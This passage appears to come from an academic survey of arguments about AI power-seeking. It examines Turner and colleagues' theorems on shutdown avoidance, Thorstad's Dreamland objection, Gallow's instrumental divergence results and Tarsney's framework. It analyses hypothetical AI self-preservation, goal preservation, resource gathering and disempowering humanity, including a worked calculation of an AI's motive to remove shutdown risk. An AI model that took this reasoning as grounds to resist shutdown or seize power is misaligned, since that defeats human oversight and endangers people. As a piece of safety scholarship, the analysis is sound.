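X ≥most Y means that, for every D, at least as many members of D's orbit give X > Y as give Y > X.

D can consist of a single known reward function, so the definition covers individual goals as well as uncertainty about goals. The phrase "at least as many" allows ties, which is necessary because a goal that values every state equally favours no act and stays the same however its values are shuffled among states. Thorstad's restatement of the definition mistakenly requires strictly more.

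The proofs pair each goal that makes shutdown optimal with one that makes carrying on optimal. If shutdown has the highest reward in some order, swapping its reward with A's gives A the highest reward, so carrying on becomes optimal. Each of the 6 orders in which shutdown is optimal has a different partner of this kind, so shutdown can't be optimal in more orders than carrying on. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of an orbit, which the act with more options can't lose.

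The result holds within every orbit, so the proof does not depend on the ignorance premise, but predictions about a real AI require something like it. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that they count every permutation equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Whether results about permutations of a goal apply to an actual agent depends on how AI systems acquire goals, which is a separate dispute.

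### The two main results

The paper's Proposition 6.9 compares two acts, *a* and *b*, that are available in the same state. Let F(a) be the set of visit distributions open to an agent that begins with *a*, and F(b) the set open to one that begins with *b*. F(a) contains a copy of F(b) if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of F(b) into a member of F(a). When it does, and the agent can't get round the choice by another route, the following hold for every discount rate from 0 to 1:

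POWER after *a* ≥most POWER after *b*

P(*a* is optimal) ≥most P(*b* is optimal)

P is the probability when the reward function is drawn from D. An act that keeps strictly more options open leads to more power for most goals and is optimal for most goals. For example, suppose a left-hand corridor leads to one end state and a right-hand corridor of the same length leads to two. Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, which also offers a second end state. Going right therefore tends to be optimal, however impatient the agent is.

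The proposition does not cover the shutdown example, since carrying on takes the agent through a junction and shutting down does not. Swapping states can't remove that extra step. Theorem 6.13 deals with such cases by considering only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, to whom the steps on the way do not matter. It compares long-run patterns, which record the share of time that an agent eventually spends in each state. Let C and C′ be two sets of patterns that the agent can reach. If C contains a copy of C′, and neither set overlaps with the other patterns that could be uniquely best, then

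P(C includes a best pattern) ≥most P(C′ includes a best pattern)

The claim about shutdown follows as a corollary. Let x be any single state in which the agent can remain forever, and suppose it could instead remain forever in at least one other state. Then

P(a pattern other than staying in x is best) ≥most P(staying in x is best)

An agent that enters the shutdown state can never leave it, so it can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

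The corollary applies to every individual end state, whether or not it resembles death. Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in these models because it is one outcome among many. Similarly, a robot that maximises average reward tends not to stay forever at the exact centre of a room, though it may pass through. If a model represented an AI's permanent rule over the world as one end state, the corollary would apply to that too.

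### When seeking power is a detour

The theorems are not true by definition, even though an agent might seem bound to prefer being able to achieve more goals. An action can lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner at first overlooked this. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with pointing out the mistake and gives an example that Shah suggested.

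An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. For example, a student can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to a trade school and then either enter a third career or go to college. The trade school leads to more POWER because it gives access to all three careers. But if each career is equally likely to be the student's favourite, going straight to college is best in two cases out of three, because the trade school would only cause delay. The final paper has a similar case with random rewards, in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to POWER of 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3.

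Turner and colleagues prove that in some kinds of environment, certain acts are both power-seeking and optimal for most goals. They do not claim that agents always seek the most powerful position available, because, as with Gallow's billionaire, a useful position may not be worth the trouble of reaching.

### How far the conditions reach

Readers who discussed the work online argued that the theorems generally fail to apply when outcomes depend on chance, when the agent can move in cycles, when it can reverse an action, or when only the action that leaves it fewer options leads to a cycle of a particular length. The final paper supports part of this criticism.

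The paper allows for chance in its definitions and states that its theorems cover it. But one set of options contains a copy of another only if the probabilities match exactly. Suppose one act leads to two end states with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a second act leads to two different ones with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping states can't turn one pair into the other, so the theorems don't apply to the choice. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and it leaves "almost similar" cases to future work.

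The average-reward result about avoiding shutdown also doesn't apply if the agent always runs some risk of accidental shutdown. Suppose that at every step it has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into the shutdown state, whatever it does. Over unlimited time it is certain to end up there, so all its policies have the same average reward. An agent that discounts the future might still want to delay shutdown, but the corollary doesn't cover such agents.

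Both results apply to the paper's main example, which contains pairs of states that the agent can move back and forth between, so the objection about cycles is too broad. The narrower objection about cycle length is correct. Suppose one path leads to a loop of three states and another leads to a thousand separate end states. Theorem 6.13 does not apply, because a loop can't be a copy of a single end state. The path to the end states is still usually optimal, because the loop's average reward can't exceed the highest reward in it. If all the rewards differ, the loop can be best in at most 3 of every 1,003 permutations of them. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a tendency to favour options.

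Reversible actions are a more serious limit. Proposition 6.9's result about POWER requires that the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the action that leaves it fewer options. Its result about optimality requires that no third action leads to the same places as the two being compared. This condition fails if the agent can undo one of the two actions and then take a third. Theorem 6.13 permits reversible actions, but it predicts where an agent ends up, not what it does next. According to "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", the prediction extends to the next action when the agent must choose between separate sets of outcomes, which the paper describes as reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

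The paper also proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that can quickly earn back what it spends therefore has almost the same POWER before and after spending it. This makes the theorems better suited to permanent choices, such as shutdown, than to everyday getting and spending of money.

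All the results also assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and chooses perfectly. The paper's appendix illustrates the second assumption with a lottery. Some policy would have the reader buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win. In another example, going left leads to two easily reached end states. Going right leads to three, but two of them require the agent to find one particular action among an astronomical number. A perfect agent has more options on the right, while an agent that learns by trial and error has more on the left. The paper also offers a modified definition of POWER for such agents, but its main theorems do not use it.

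Turner later criticised the work for a different reason. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an informal account of the theorems, calling the account "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". It had treated the reward function as a trained system's goal, but Turner had come to think that rewards during training shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Turner also conceded to an earlier critic that reasoning about optimal policies at all had been a mistake. Even so, Turner remained proud of the paper and considered its sequel with Tadepalli, which drops the assumption of optimality, more relevant to real systems.

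### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems applied to a superintelligent AI, and showed that for most goals it would avoid being shut down, this would be the wrong conclusion for an argument about catastrophe, which needs the catastrophic pursuit claim. The shutdown claim helps at a later stage, by explaining why people could not switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity. Thorstad calls substituting the shutdown claim for the catastrophic pursuit claim "premise shifting".

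Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they offer no proof. They also write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

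Part of the conjecture is true in a simple model. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between gathering resources, which gives access to 100 end states, and not gathering them, which gives access to 10 others. If the agent cares only about its average reward and all the rewards differ, gathering is optimal in 100 of every 110 permutations of the rewards across the end states. However, the model assumes that resources open up new outcomes and that the choice is permanent, and it contains no other agents who could lose anything. Each of these assumptions would need its own evidence before the result could support a claim about human disempowerment.

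Keeping options open can also favour leaving things alone. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would remove options, so optimal policies tend not to do it. An AI that destroyed humanity would likewise lose every future that involves people. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, similarly argues that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Whether a takeover would open up more outcomes than it closed off depends on the circumstances, which the theorems take as given.

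The best reply is that an AI that resists shutdown once still faces the risk of shutdown for as long as people can try again. The surest way to remove that risk may be to remove people's ability to shut it down. Thorstad accepts that the argument would succeed if AI systems regarded disempowering humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown.

The strength of an AI's motive to avoid shutdown can depend heavily on its discount factor, γ. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI receives a reward of 1 for each year it runs and nothing after shutdown, and that people have a 1% chance of shutting it down each year. With γ = 0.99 per year, running forever is worth 100, but the risk of shutdown lowers the expected value to about 50, so the AI would give up a lot of reward to remove that risk. With γ = 0.9, running forever is worth 10 and the risk lowers this only to about 9.2, so the AI would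 have much less reason to give up reward or attempt something dangerous to remove it.

The reply is therefore strongest for AI systems that care about the distant future, and Turner and colleagues restrict their own conjecture to such systems. But it supports only a motive to reduce the risk of shutdown, and disempowering humanity is just one way to do that. An AI might also make itself too useful to switch off, keep backup copies or reach an agreement with its operators. To get from this motive to catastrophe, a defender has to show that a takeover would serve most goals better than these alternatives, which is the comparison the theorems were supposed to provide.

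### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad's other objection is to how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between many harmless states inside. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorems' reasoning most goals favour entering it.

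In the earlier example, shutdown was one of four end states. If Dreamland has ten of 13 end states, the best end state is in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. The table shows how this proportion changes with the number of end states, assuming little discounting and no two equal rewards.

| End states in the harmless region | End states elsewhere | Share of permutations in which the best one is in the harmless region |
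|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 3 | 1/4 (25%) |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 10 (Dreamland) | 3 | 10/13 (77%) |
| 10 (Dreamland) | 13 | 10/23 (43%) |

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily remedy the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching AI systems about it. If defenders reply that a sophisticated agent would see the ten states as versions of the same thing and value them much alike, they give up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. That argument relied on shutdown being one state among many, and on this reply the number of states doesn't matter. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier and longer version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) adds that defenders would then have to discuss how agents actually evaluate states, and would lose most of what the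 theorems offer.

A defender can accept the first option and deny that the remedy would work. A computer can count sheep, so an AI that stayed outside Dreamland could presumably count them there too. The agent would then have ten sheep-counting outcomes outside besides the original three, as in the last row of the table, and staying out would again be best in a majority of permutations. Dreamland would tempt most agents only if it offered possibilities that they could not recreate outside. This is a good reply for powerful AI systems, which could run almost any program they liked, but it produces a majority of only 57%. It also requires treating counting sheep inside Dreamland and counting the same sheep outside as different outcomes, although an agent that cared only about the counting would see no difference between them.

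### Which outcomes count as different

The problem would be less serious if there were a correct way to count states. Turner discusses the charge that there isn't one in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, which quotes a reader's worry that POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the design of the model. In one version, adding a record of past actions to each state's description can turn a network of states into a tree in which every state has equal POWER. In another, what looks like one end state is really a million similar ones, and most optimal policies would head for one of them.

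Turner once accepted this objection but rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*, arguing that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the model. For example, an analyst can't make a ghost in Pac-Man attractive to the agent by counting being eaten as a million different outcomes.

Turner's reply works against objections that only redescribe outcomes. The theorems depend on the range of visit distributions that the agent can choose from. Suppose a machine that has been switched off might end up in any of ten warehouses. If it can't influence which one, shutting down is still a single option, however finely someone describes the result. Keeping a record of past actions also makes no difference if a machine that is off can't act.

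But Dreamland's designers change what the agent can do rather than just redescribing it, so even a perfectly objective count gives it ten end states. A more ordinary example makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose engineers modify an off switch so that the AI can choose which of ten colours a small light will show after it shuts down. The AI now has ten ways to shut down. In the original example, this change would have raised the proportion of permutations favouring shutdown from 25% to 77%, but nobody would expect a coloured light to make AI systems so much more willing to be switched off.

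The count is misleading here because a permutation can give the red light a reward of 3 and the green light a reward of 0 as easily as it can give different rewards to a cured disease and an uncured one. We can use an objective list of states to identify which differences an agent's goal could reflect, but not which ones it is likely to reflect.

One could instead count physical arrangements. An active AI with many resources can bring about far more arrangements of matter than a machine in a sealed room, however many colours its light can show. Most goals would then again favour staying active, and most would probably favour gathering resources. But nearly all the goals in such a count would be about the exact positions of particles, with no pattern that a person would recognise. We can therefore infer little from this count about an AI that wants to prove theorems or run a warehouse.

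The alternative is to treat two outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them. The ten colours then become one outcome for almost any sensible goal, and Dreamland shrinks as well. But the list of outcomes now depends on the agent's goal, so there is no fixed set of states whose rewards one could shuffle to find out what most goals favour. A defender could choose an intermediate description that includes only the differences an AI is likely to care about, but this would require evidence about what AI systems are likely to want.

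## Gallow's instrumental divergence: random desires and rational choice

The power-seeking theorems rest on counting the ways of rearranging an agent's rewards, whereas Gallow starts from a probability distribution over an AI's desires. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) grants that a superintelligent AI has desires and that, without careful design, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. Critics of the default claim often reject these assumptions. Gallow then asks which choices rationality makes more probable.

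He makes both concessions for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to ask why a system that plays chess or directs air traffic would need to want anything, and fair to suspect that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to want something else. He sets these doubts aside to find out whether, given the premises defenders ask for, the pursuit claim is true and strong enough to support the default claim.

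### Worlds, desires and random samples

Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function, D, which assigns a number to each "world", or possible way the world could turn out. The better a world satisfies the agent, the higher its number. A world includes the whole of history, so an agent can care about what happens after its own destruction. To calculate the expected utility of an act A, Gallow weights each D(W) by P_A(W), the probability of world W on the supposition that the agent does A. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret that supposition, but Gallow's results hold on each of the main views.

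Much depends on how much detail a world contains. In a *small-world* decision, at least one world could result from two different acts. Suppose worlds differ only in how many digits of pi an AI calculates. The AI could then reach the 10-trillion-digit world whether it disables its off switch or leaves it alone. In a *grand-world* decision, worlds include enough detail about what the agent did that no world can result from two different acts. Calculating 10 trillion digits with the switch disabled and doing so with the switch untouched are then different worlds, and the AI may prefer either. Gallow mostly works with grand worlds, because real agents live in a grand world and may care about what they do as well as what results.

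He calls desires "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for them meet three main conditions:

- **Equal means.** We expect every world to satisfy the agent to the same degree, μ.
- **Symmetry.** For each world, D is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- **Independence.** Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

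A further technical condition gives exact ties between worlds zero probability. For one result, Gallow also assumes that D follows the same normal distribution (bell curve) for every world, and calls such desires "sampled normally".

### The five propositions

In plain words, Gallow proves the following:

1. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires make the first more rational and infinitely many make the second more rational.
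2. In any grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make any given act more rational than every alternative.
3. If desires are sampled randomly, any two acts are equally likely to be the more rational of the pair.
4. If desires are sampled normally, then in a grand-world decision an act is more likely to be the best one the less it leaves to chance.
5. If desires are sampled randomly, then in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the best.

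Propositions 1 and 2 are only warm-ups, as Gallow acknowledges, since a claim about what most desires favour can hold despite any number of exceptions. But they do show how grand worlds differ from small ones. Suppose that for each world, the agent has an act that is certain to bring it about, plus one more act that could lead to any of the worlds. If the worlds are small, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, because the agent can pick its favourite world, but if they are grand, the uncertain act could be best, because the agent might enjoy not knowing what the future holds.

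Proposition 3 is the most damaging to the convergence thesis, and a reflection argument shows why it is true. Reflecting any desire function around μ turns a world 3 points above the average into a world 3 points below it. Given symmetry and independence, the reflected function is exactly as probable as the original, and it reverses every preference between acts. Suppose μ is 5 and an agent values three worlds at 8, 4 and 6. Act A leads to the first world for certain, and act B gives an even chance of the other two, so their expected utilities are 8 and 5. The reflected agent values the worlds at 2, 6 and 4, so A has an expected utility of 2 and B still has 5. Every agent that prefers A therefore has an equally probable counterpart that prefers B.

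An act that is preferred to each alternative half the time may be the best of the whole set less often than that. Proposition 5 guarantees each act at least a 25% chance of being the best of three, and at least a 12.5% chance of being the best of four. An act's chance is close to this minimum if its consequences are so uncertain that its expected utility is almost sure to be average. It is then best only when every alternative is below average, which is as likely as two coins both landing heads, or three coins if there are four acts.

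Proposition 3 also limits how likely any act is to be the best one. To be best, an act has to beat every alternative, and it has only a 50% chance of beating any one of them. So under Gallow's assumptions, no single act in a one-off decision, including seizing power, is more likely than not to be the best. To show that random desires make power-seeking probable, a defender has to look at decisions made in stages, where one early step can belong to many different plans.

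### Leaving less to chance

Gallow finds three biases that survive even under random desires. One favours acts with predictable consequences. He measures predictability by the magnitude of P_A, which is the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

An act that is certain to lead to one world has a magnitude of 1, and the magnitude falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. The table shows the chance that each of three acts is the best if desires are drawn from a normal distribution.

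| Consequences of the act | ‖P_A‖ | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|
| One world for certain | 1.00 | 38% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely worlds | 0.50 | 29% |

These are also the chances in Gallow's own illustration. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages over many independent draws, so good and bad results tend to cancel out. The predictable act is more likely to be wonderful and, by the same amount, more likely to be terrible. Since the agent picks the best act, only the chance of being wonderful matters.

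This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Gallow points out that an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it has become more intelligent, so cognitive enhancement probably leaves more to chance. Survival may also leave more to chance if the agent is novel and disruptive, because the future could be easier to predict without it.

### Keeping desires unchanged

Gallow's second bias, against changing one's own desires, confirms an item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it would choose *a*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, it gains nothing from the change. The change makes no difference if the agent already prefers *a*, and leaves it with the option it currently likes less if it prefers *b*.

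The bias persists in a grand world, where the agent might like or dislike the change for its own sake. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds later, while changing them gives it a single world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the single world is the best a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. With ten later options, that probability would be 10/11, or about 91%.

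Gallow expects desire preservation to be more likely than desire change in a great many decisions, though not in all, and calls it the most plausible of Bostrom's five goals. As an exception, he describes an agent that wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one reverses the change. Letting its desires change is the best way for this agent to get what it currently wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* raises a separate dispute about whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

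### Take or Wait

The remaining bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Gallow illustrates it with a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes, and the agent knows them all in advance and must take the last one if it gets that far. If the value of each prize is an independent draw from the same distribution, each has a 20% chance of being the agent's favourite. A forward-looking agent therefore waits on the first day 80% of the time. With 100 prizes, it waits on the first day 99% of the time.

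Proposition 3 still holds. The plan to take the first prize is as likely to be better than the plan to take the fifth as it is to be worse. But four of the five plans begin with waiting, so waiting is the more probable first move.

Gallow shows that the bias doesn't depend on how we answer a contested question about rational planning. A *resolute* agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another act would later have a higher expected utility. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and plans around that. Ulysses was sophisticated in this sense when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, since he expected to steer towards the Sirens if he was free to. The resolute agent usually waits because most plans involve waiting, and the sophisticated agent usually does because it compares the first prize with the best of the later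 ones. In this game both take the first prize 20% of the time, though Gallow warns that the size of the bias can differ between them in other decisions.

### Russian roulette

An agent that favours future choices does not necessarily favour staying alive, even though a destroyed agent has no choices. Gallow's example is a version of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again.

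Suppose the game lasts at most five rounds. The agent then has six plans: take the safe option immediately, or play one, two, three, four or five rounds and stop. Only the first plan avoids the gun, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of the six has a five-in-six chance of playing at least one round, and about a one-in-three chance of dying. Gallow concludes that favouring acts that *might* lead to more choices is different from favouring acts that guarantee them, and from favouring self-preservation.

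The logical point is correct, but the example works because the safe option leads to no further choices. Agents that stay out of danger usually have many choices left. Suppose an agent must choose between safety and a single round of roulette, and can then complete any one of 100 projects if it survives. If its desires are drawn from a normal distribution, and it regards a project completed after playing as a different world from the same project completed in safety, it chooses safety roughly three-quarters of the time. Random desires then favour survival, because death removes the chance to pick the best project. Gallow would not necessarily disagree, since he holds that whether an agent protects its life depends sensitively on the decision it faces. A defender can answer with the plausible empirical claim that decisions in which survival leads to more choices are far more common than Gallow's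 version of roulette.

### "Likelier" and "likely"

Would any of these biases lead an AI to destroy humanity? Gallow takes them in turn and finds each case unclear:

- **Predictability.** A future without people might be more predictable. But a plan to eliminate them could depend at many points on how they respond, which would leave a great deal to chance.
- **Preserving desires.** People might try to shut an AI down in order to change its desires, which gives it a reason to stop them. People might also help it to satisfy those desires.
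- **Later choices.** People might threaten the AI's existence and so its future choices. On the other hand, living among other agents forces an agent to make more decisions, so a world without people could involve fewer choices.

He adds that, for all three, one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People like round numbers, so someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an AI could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to gardening without being at all likely to do either.

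The warning works better against some biases than others. The preference for predictable acts can never raise the probability of a single act above 50%, and in the example above it changed the probabilities by only a few points. The preference for later choices has no such limit, and Gallow himself describes an agent in Take or Wait as "incredibly likely" to wait. If exterminating humanity were the step that kept nearly all of an AI's plans open, random desires would make extermination likely in the ordinary sense. The best response to that worry is Gallow's other point, that nobody has shown extermination is such a step.

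Small probabilities can also matter. Proposition 5 implies that an AI with exactly four options, one of which was to exterminate humanity, would have at least a 12.5% chance of choosing extermination. Few people would accept such a risk. Tarsney comments that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent showing power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. Neither figure would establish the default claim, which is about what we should expect, but a case for precaution does not need it. Gallow accepts that the biases may give us reason to worry.

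Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite Gallow's results, are sympathetic to a related doubt about how far instrumental convergence goes. A nation-state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. Similarly, an AI could want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction.

But randomly sampled desires would rarely give human welfare any special weight, which creates a danger that Gallow's three biases don't measure. Suppose an AI could bring about any one of a million worlds, and only a thousand of them contained people. If its desires for all the worlds were independent draws from the same distribution, its favourite world would have a 99.9% chance of containing no people. The AI would then destroy humanity, or let it die out, as part of getting what it ultimately wanted. This argument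 depends on the ignorance premise, the AI's enormous power and a particular way of counting worlds, not on instrumental convergence. Gallow's results limit what convergence adds to the case for catastrophe, but they don't show that a superintelligence with random desires would be safe.

### Should similar worlds have independent values?

Critics of the argument have focused on independence, which is hard to believe of any real agent. We would expect an AI that loves a world with a million paperclips to feel much the same about a world with a million and one. Under independence, however, we can't infer anything about its view of the second world from its view of the first.

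Without the assumption that desires for different worlds are unrelated, Proposition 3 can still hold while Proposition 5 fails. Suppose an AI cares only about the number of paperclips, is equally likely to want more or fewer of them, and can make one, two or three million. Any two of these acts are still equally likely to be preferred, as in Proposition 3, because the proof needs only that each desire function and its reflection are equally probable. Proposition 5 implies at least a 25% chance that the AI makes two million, but it would never do so whether it wanted more paperclips or fewer. The guarantee that every act has some chance of being the best depends on the assumption.

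Assuming independence may also leave out what makes resources useful. A commenter on an online draft of the paper complained that none of its models includes anything like acquiring resources or technology, and proposed one that does. In it, an agent has a very long series of opportunities to alter the world, and can use some of the early ones to increase the effect of its later actions. The commenter expected the vast majority of random utility functions to favour gaining this greater influence first.

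Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what random desires would favour in this case. He was confident only that a resolute agent would be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. He saw one bias towards a power-seeking first step, because more plans start with one, and a competing bias against it, because those plans are somewhat less predictable, which makes each of them less likely to be the best. He called it "a pretty difficult question" which bias would be stronger.

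In a simplified version, an agent can work with its bare hands, which lets it bring about any of 10 results, or build a tool first, which lets it bring about any of 100. Each plan leads to its result with certainty. If the agent treats all 110 combinations of method and result as different worlds whose values are drawn independently from one distribution, building the tool is the best first step in 100 of 110 cases, or 91%, just as gathering resources was in the earlier count of permutations. Any one plan that uses the tool is still no more likely to be best than any one plan that doesn't. The tool is useful even though the agent's desires are independent, because it widens the range of results the agent can reach.

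The example also shows why Proposition 3 can't settle whether agents will seek resources. Its proof assumes that the consequences of each act don't depend on what the agent wants. But an agent that builds a tool will use it to get what the agent wants, so the consequences of building it do depend on the agent's desires. An agent with the reflected desires would build the same tool and use it for something else.

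Replacing independence with a more realistic assumption would not always help the defender, though. In Take or Wait, the first prize could be a bicycle and the other four almost identical mugs. An agent that likes one mug about as much as another is effectively choosing between a bicycle and a mug, so the chance that it waits falls from 80% to about 50%. The value of having more options depends on how different they are by the agent's own standards.

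Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some grains of truth but is mostly false. His reason is that, for most of Bostrom's goals, there are some decisions in which a randomly motivated superintelligence has no better than even odds of pursuing the goal. But Bostrom's thesis is about "a wide range of situations", so the existence of such decisions doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require some idea of which decisions a superintelligence will usually face. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to possible decisions, so his results leave this part of the dispute open. They do challenge anyone who treats convergence as a consequence of rationality alone, since a defender also has to describe the decisions a superintelligence will face.

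### How much conduct should count

Grand worlds let an agent care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. If we add independence, an agent that loves having a paperclip made by hand is equally likely to love or hate having the same paperclip made by machine. It is hard to call either method a means to the agent's end, because the two methods share no end.

The table compares this assumption with the opposite one, that the agent cares only about results. It uses the examples above, with normally sampled desires and a coin toss to settle ties.

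| Choice | Agent cares only about results | Every combination of conduct and result has an independent value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its desires before choosing between *a* and *b* | 75% | 67% |
| Build a tool that extends its reach from 10 results to 100 | 95% | 91% |
| Choose safety over one round of roulette, with 100 projects to follow | 99% | about 77% |

Preferences about conduct weaken the tendency in every row but don't reverse it. Tarsney expects something similar of power in general. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. But we could no longer be certain that any particular agent would, because it might have a very strong aversion.

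Gallow has good reason not to assume that an AI cares only about results. People often refuse to lie or steal even when it would get them what they want, and developers might train an AI to refuse too. But giving conduct and results equal and independent weight is just as much an assumption about the AI's desires, so neither column of the table describes complete ignorance.

### Whose ignorance?

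When readers of the draft questioned his assumptions, Gallow replied that his account of rationality was standard and that objections should focus on how he assigned probabilities to desires. He had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the convergence thesis. If it was wrong, he wanted defenders to say which distribution they had in mind. The challenge is fair because Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about most goals, or a wide range of them, without saying how to measure the range.

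One answer is that defenders have in mind goals with narrow targets. The usual examples, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, leave an agent dissatisfied with almost every future except the few in which it has achieved an enormous amount. Gallow's symmetry condition makes such an agent exactly as probable as its reflection, which is happy with almost everything and wants only to avoid a few disasters. Suppose there are 11 worlds, and an agent can have one particular world for certain or an equal chance of each of the other ten. If it values a single world at 1 and the rest at 0, and any world is equally likely to be the valuable one, it prefers the gamble in 10 cases out of 11. If it instead values a single world at 0 and the rest at 1, it prefers the certain world just as often. The preferences balance only if both kinds of agent are equally common. Tarsney assumes neither independence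 nor this kind of symmetry, which is one reason his results differ from Gallow's.

Defenders could also answer that they mean goals an AI could actually have. Suppose a world consisted of 1,000 facts, each true or false. There would be about 10^301 possible worlds, and a typical random desire function would need a separate number for each. No physical memory could store them all, because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. An AI's desires must therefore follow some pattern that takes far less space to write down. Arbital's definition of convergence already refers to "compactly describable" goals. Patterned goals tend to give similar worlds similar values, so they violate independence. They also often concern results an agent could bring about in several ways.

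Current defenders don't rely on a uniform distribution either. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods could end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or shape. Its instrumental goals would be easier to predict, just as almost all drivers sometimes need to stop for fuel, though their destinations vary. This comparison assumes a good deal of structure. Drivers need fuel because their destinations are some distance away and their cars burn it, whatever they plan to do when they arrive.

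Defenders can therefore reject Gallow's distribution. It assumes nothing about an AI's desires that would favour one result over another, and the biases that remain are hard to connect with extinction. A distribution that favours narrow targets, simple patterns or an interest in results over conduct would produce stronger convergence. Defenders would then have to show that the AI systems people build will have desires like that. Gallow thinks the work should go into empirical research on which desires future AI systems are likely to have, and whether they will have any.

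## Tarsney's partial defence: power as a wider range of reachable outcomes

Gallow tested the convergence thesis with a particular kind of probability distribution over an AI's desires. Tarsney tries to avoid choosing one. He assumes very little about an agent's goals or surroundings, and proves some results about its preference for power. He also proves that some choices can't be predicted without further assumptions. He aims to partly vindicate one premise of the argument for AI risk, and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

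### Positions and the lotteries they offer

Tarsney represents choice with a decision tree, a branching diagram that ends in final outcomes. At some branching points the agent chooses the path, and at others the path is random, with probabilities fixed in advance. A strategy specifies what the agent will do wherever it has a choice, and can include choosing at random. Each strategy results in a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome.

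Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The red button leads to outcome 1, and the green button gives an even chance of outcomes 2 and 3. If we write the chances of the three outcomes in order, the agent can have (100%, 0%, 0%) or (0%, 50%, 50%). If it tosses a fair coin to choose a button, it gets (50%, 25%, 25%), and biased coins give it every other mixture of the two options. Regardless of the agent's goals, this set of lotteries describes what it can do from its current position.

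An agent that maximises expected utility values a position at the expected utility of the best lottery available there. Tarsney assigns a utility from 0 to 1 to final outcomes of any kind, whereas Turner and colleagues add up rewards for the states an agent visits. He also assumes that the agent is certain its goals will not change.

To represent ignorance about those goals, he uses a "randomly generated" utility function. The probability distribution behind it can be any that meets three conditions:

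- **Symmetry.** Shuffling the same utilities among the outcomes never makes a utility function more or less probable.
- **Regularity.** The distribution gives some probability to every region in the space of possible utility functions, however small the region.
- **Non-uniformity.** There is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such a system would in effect have no goals.

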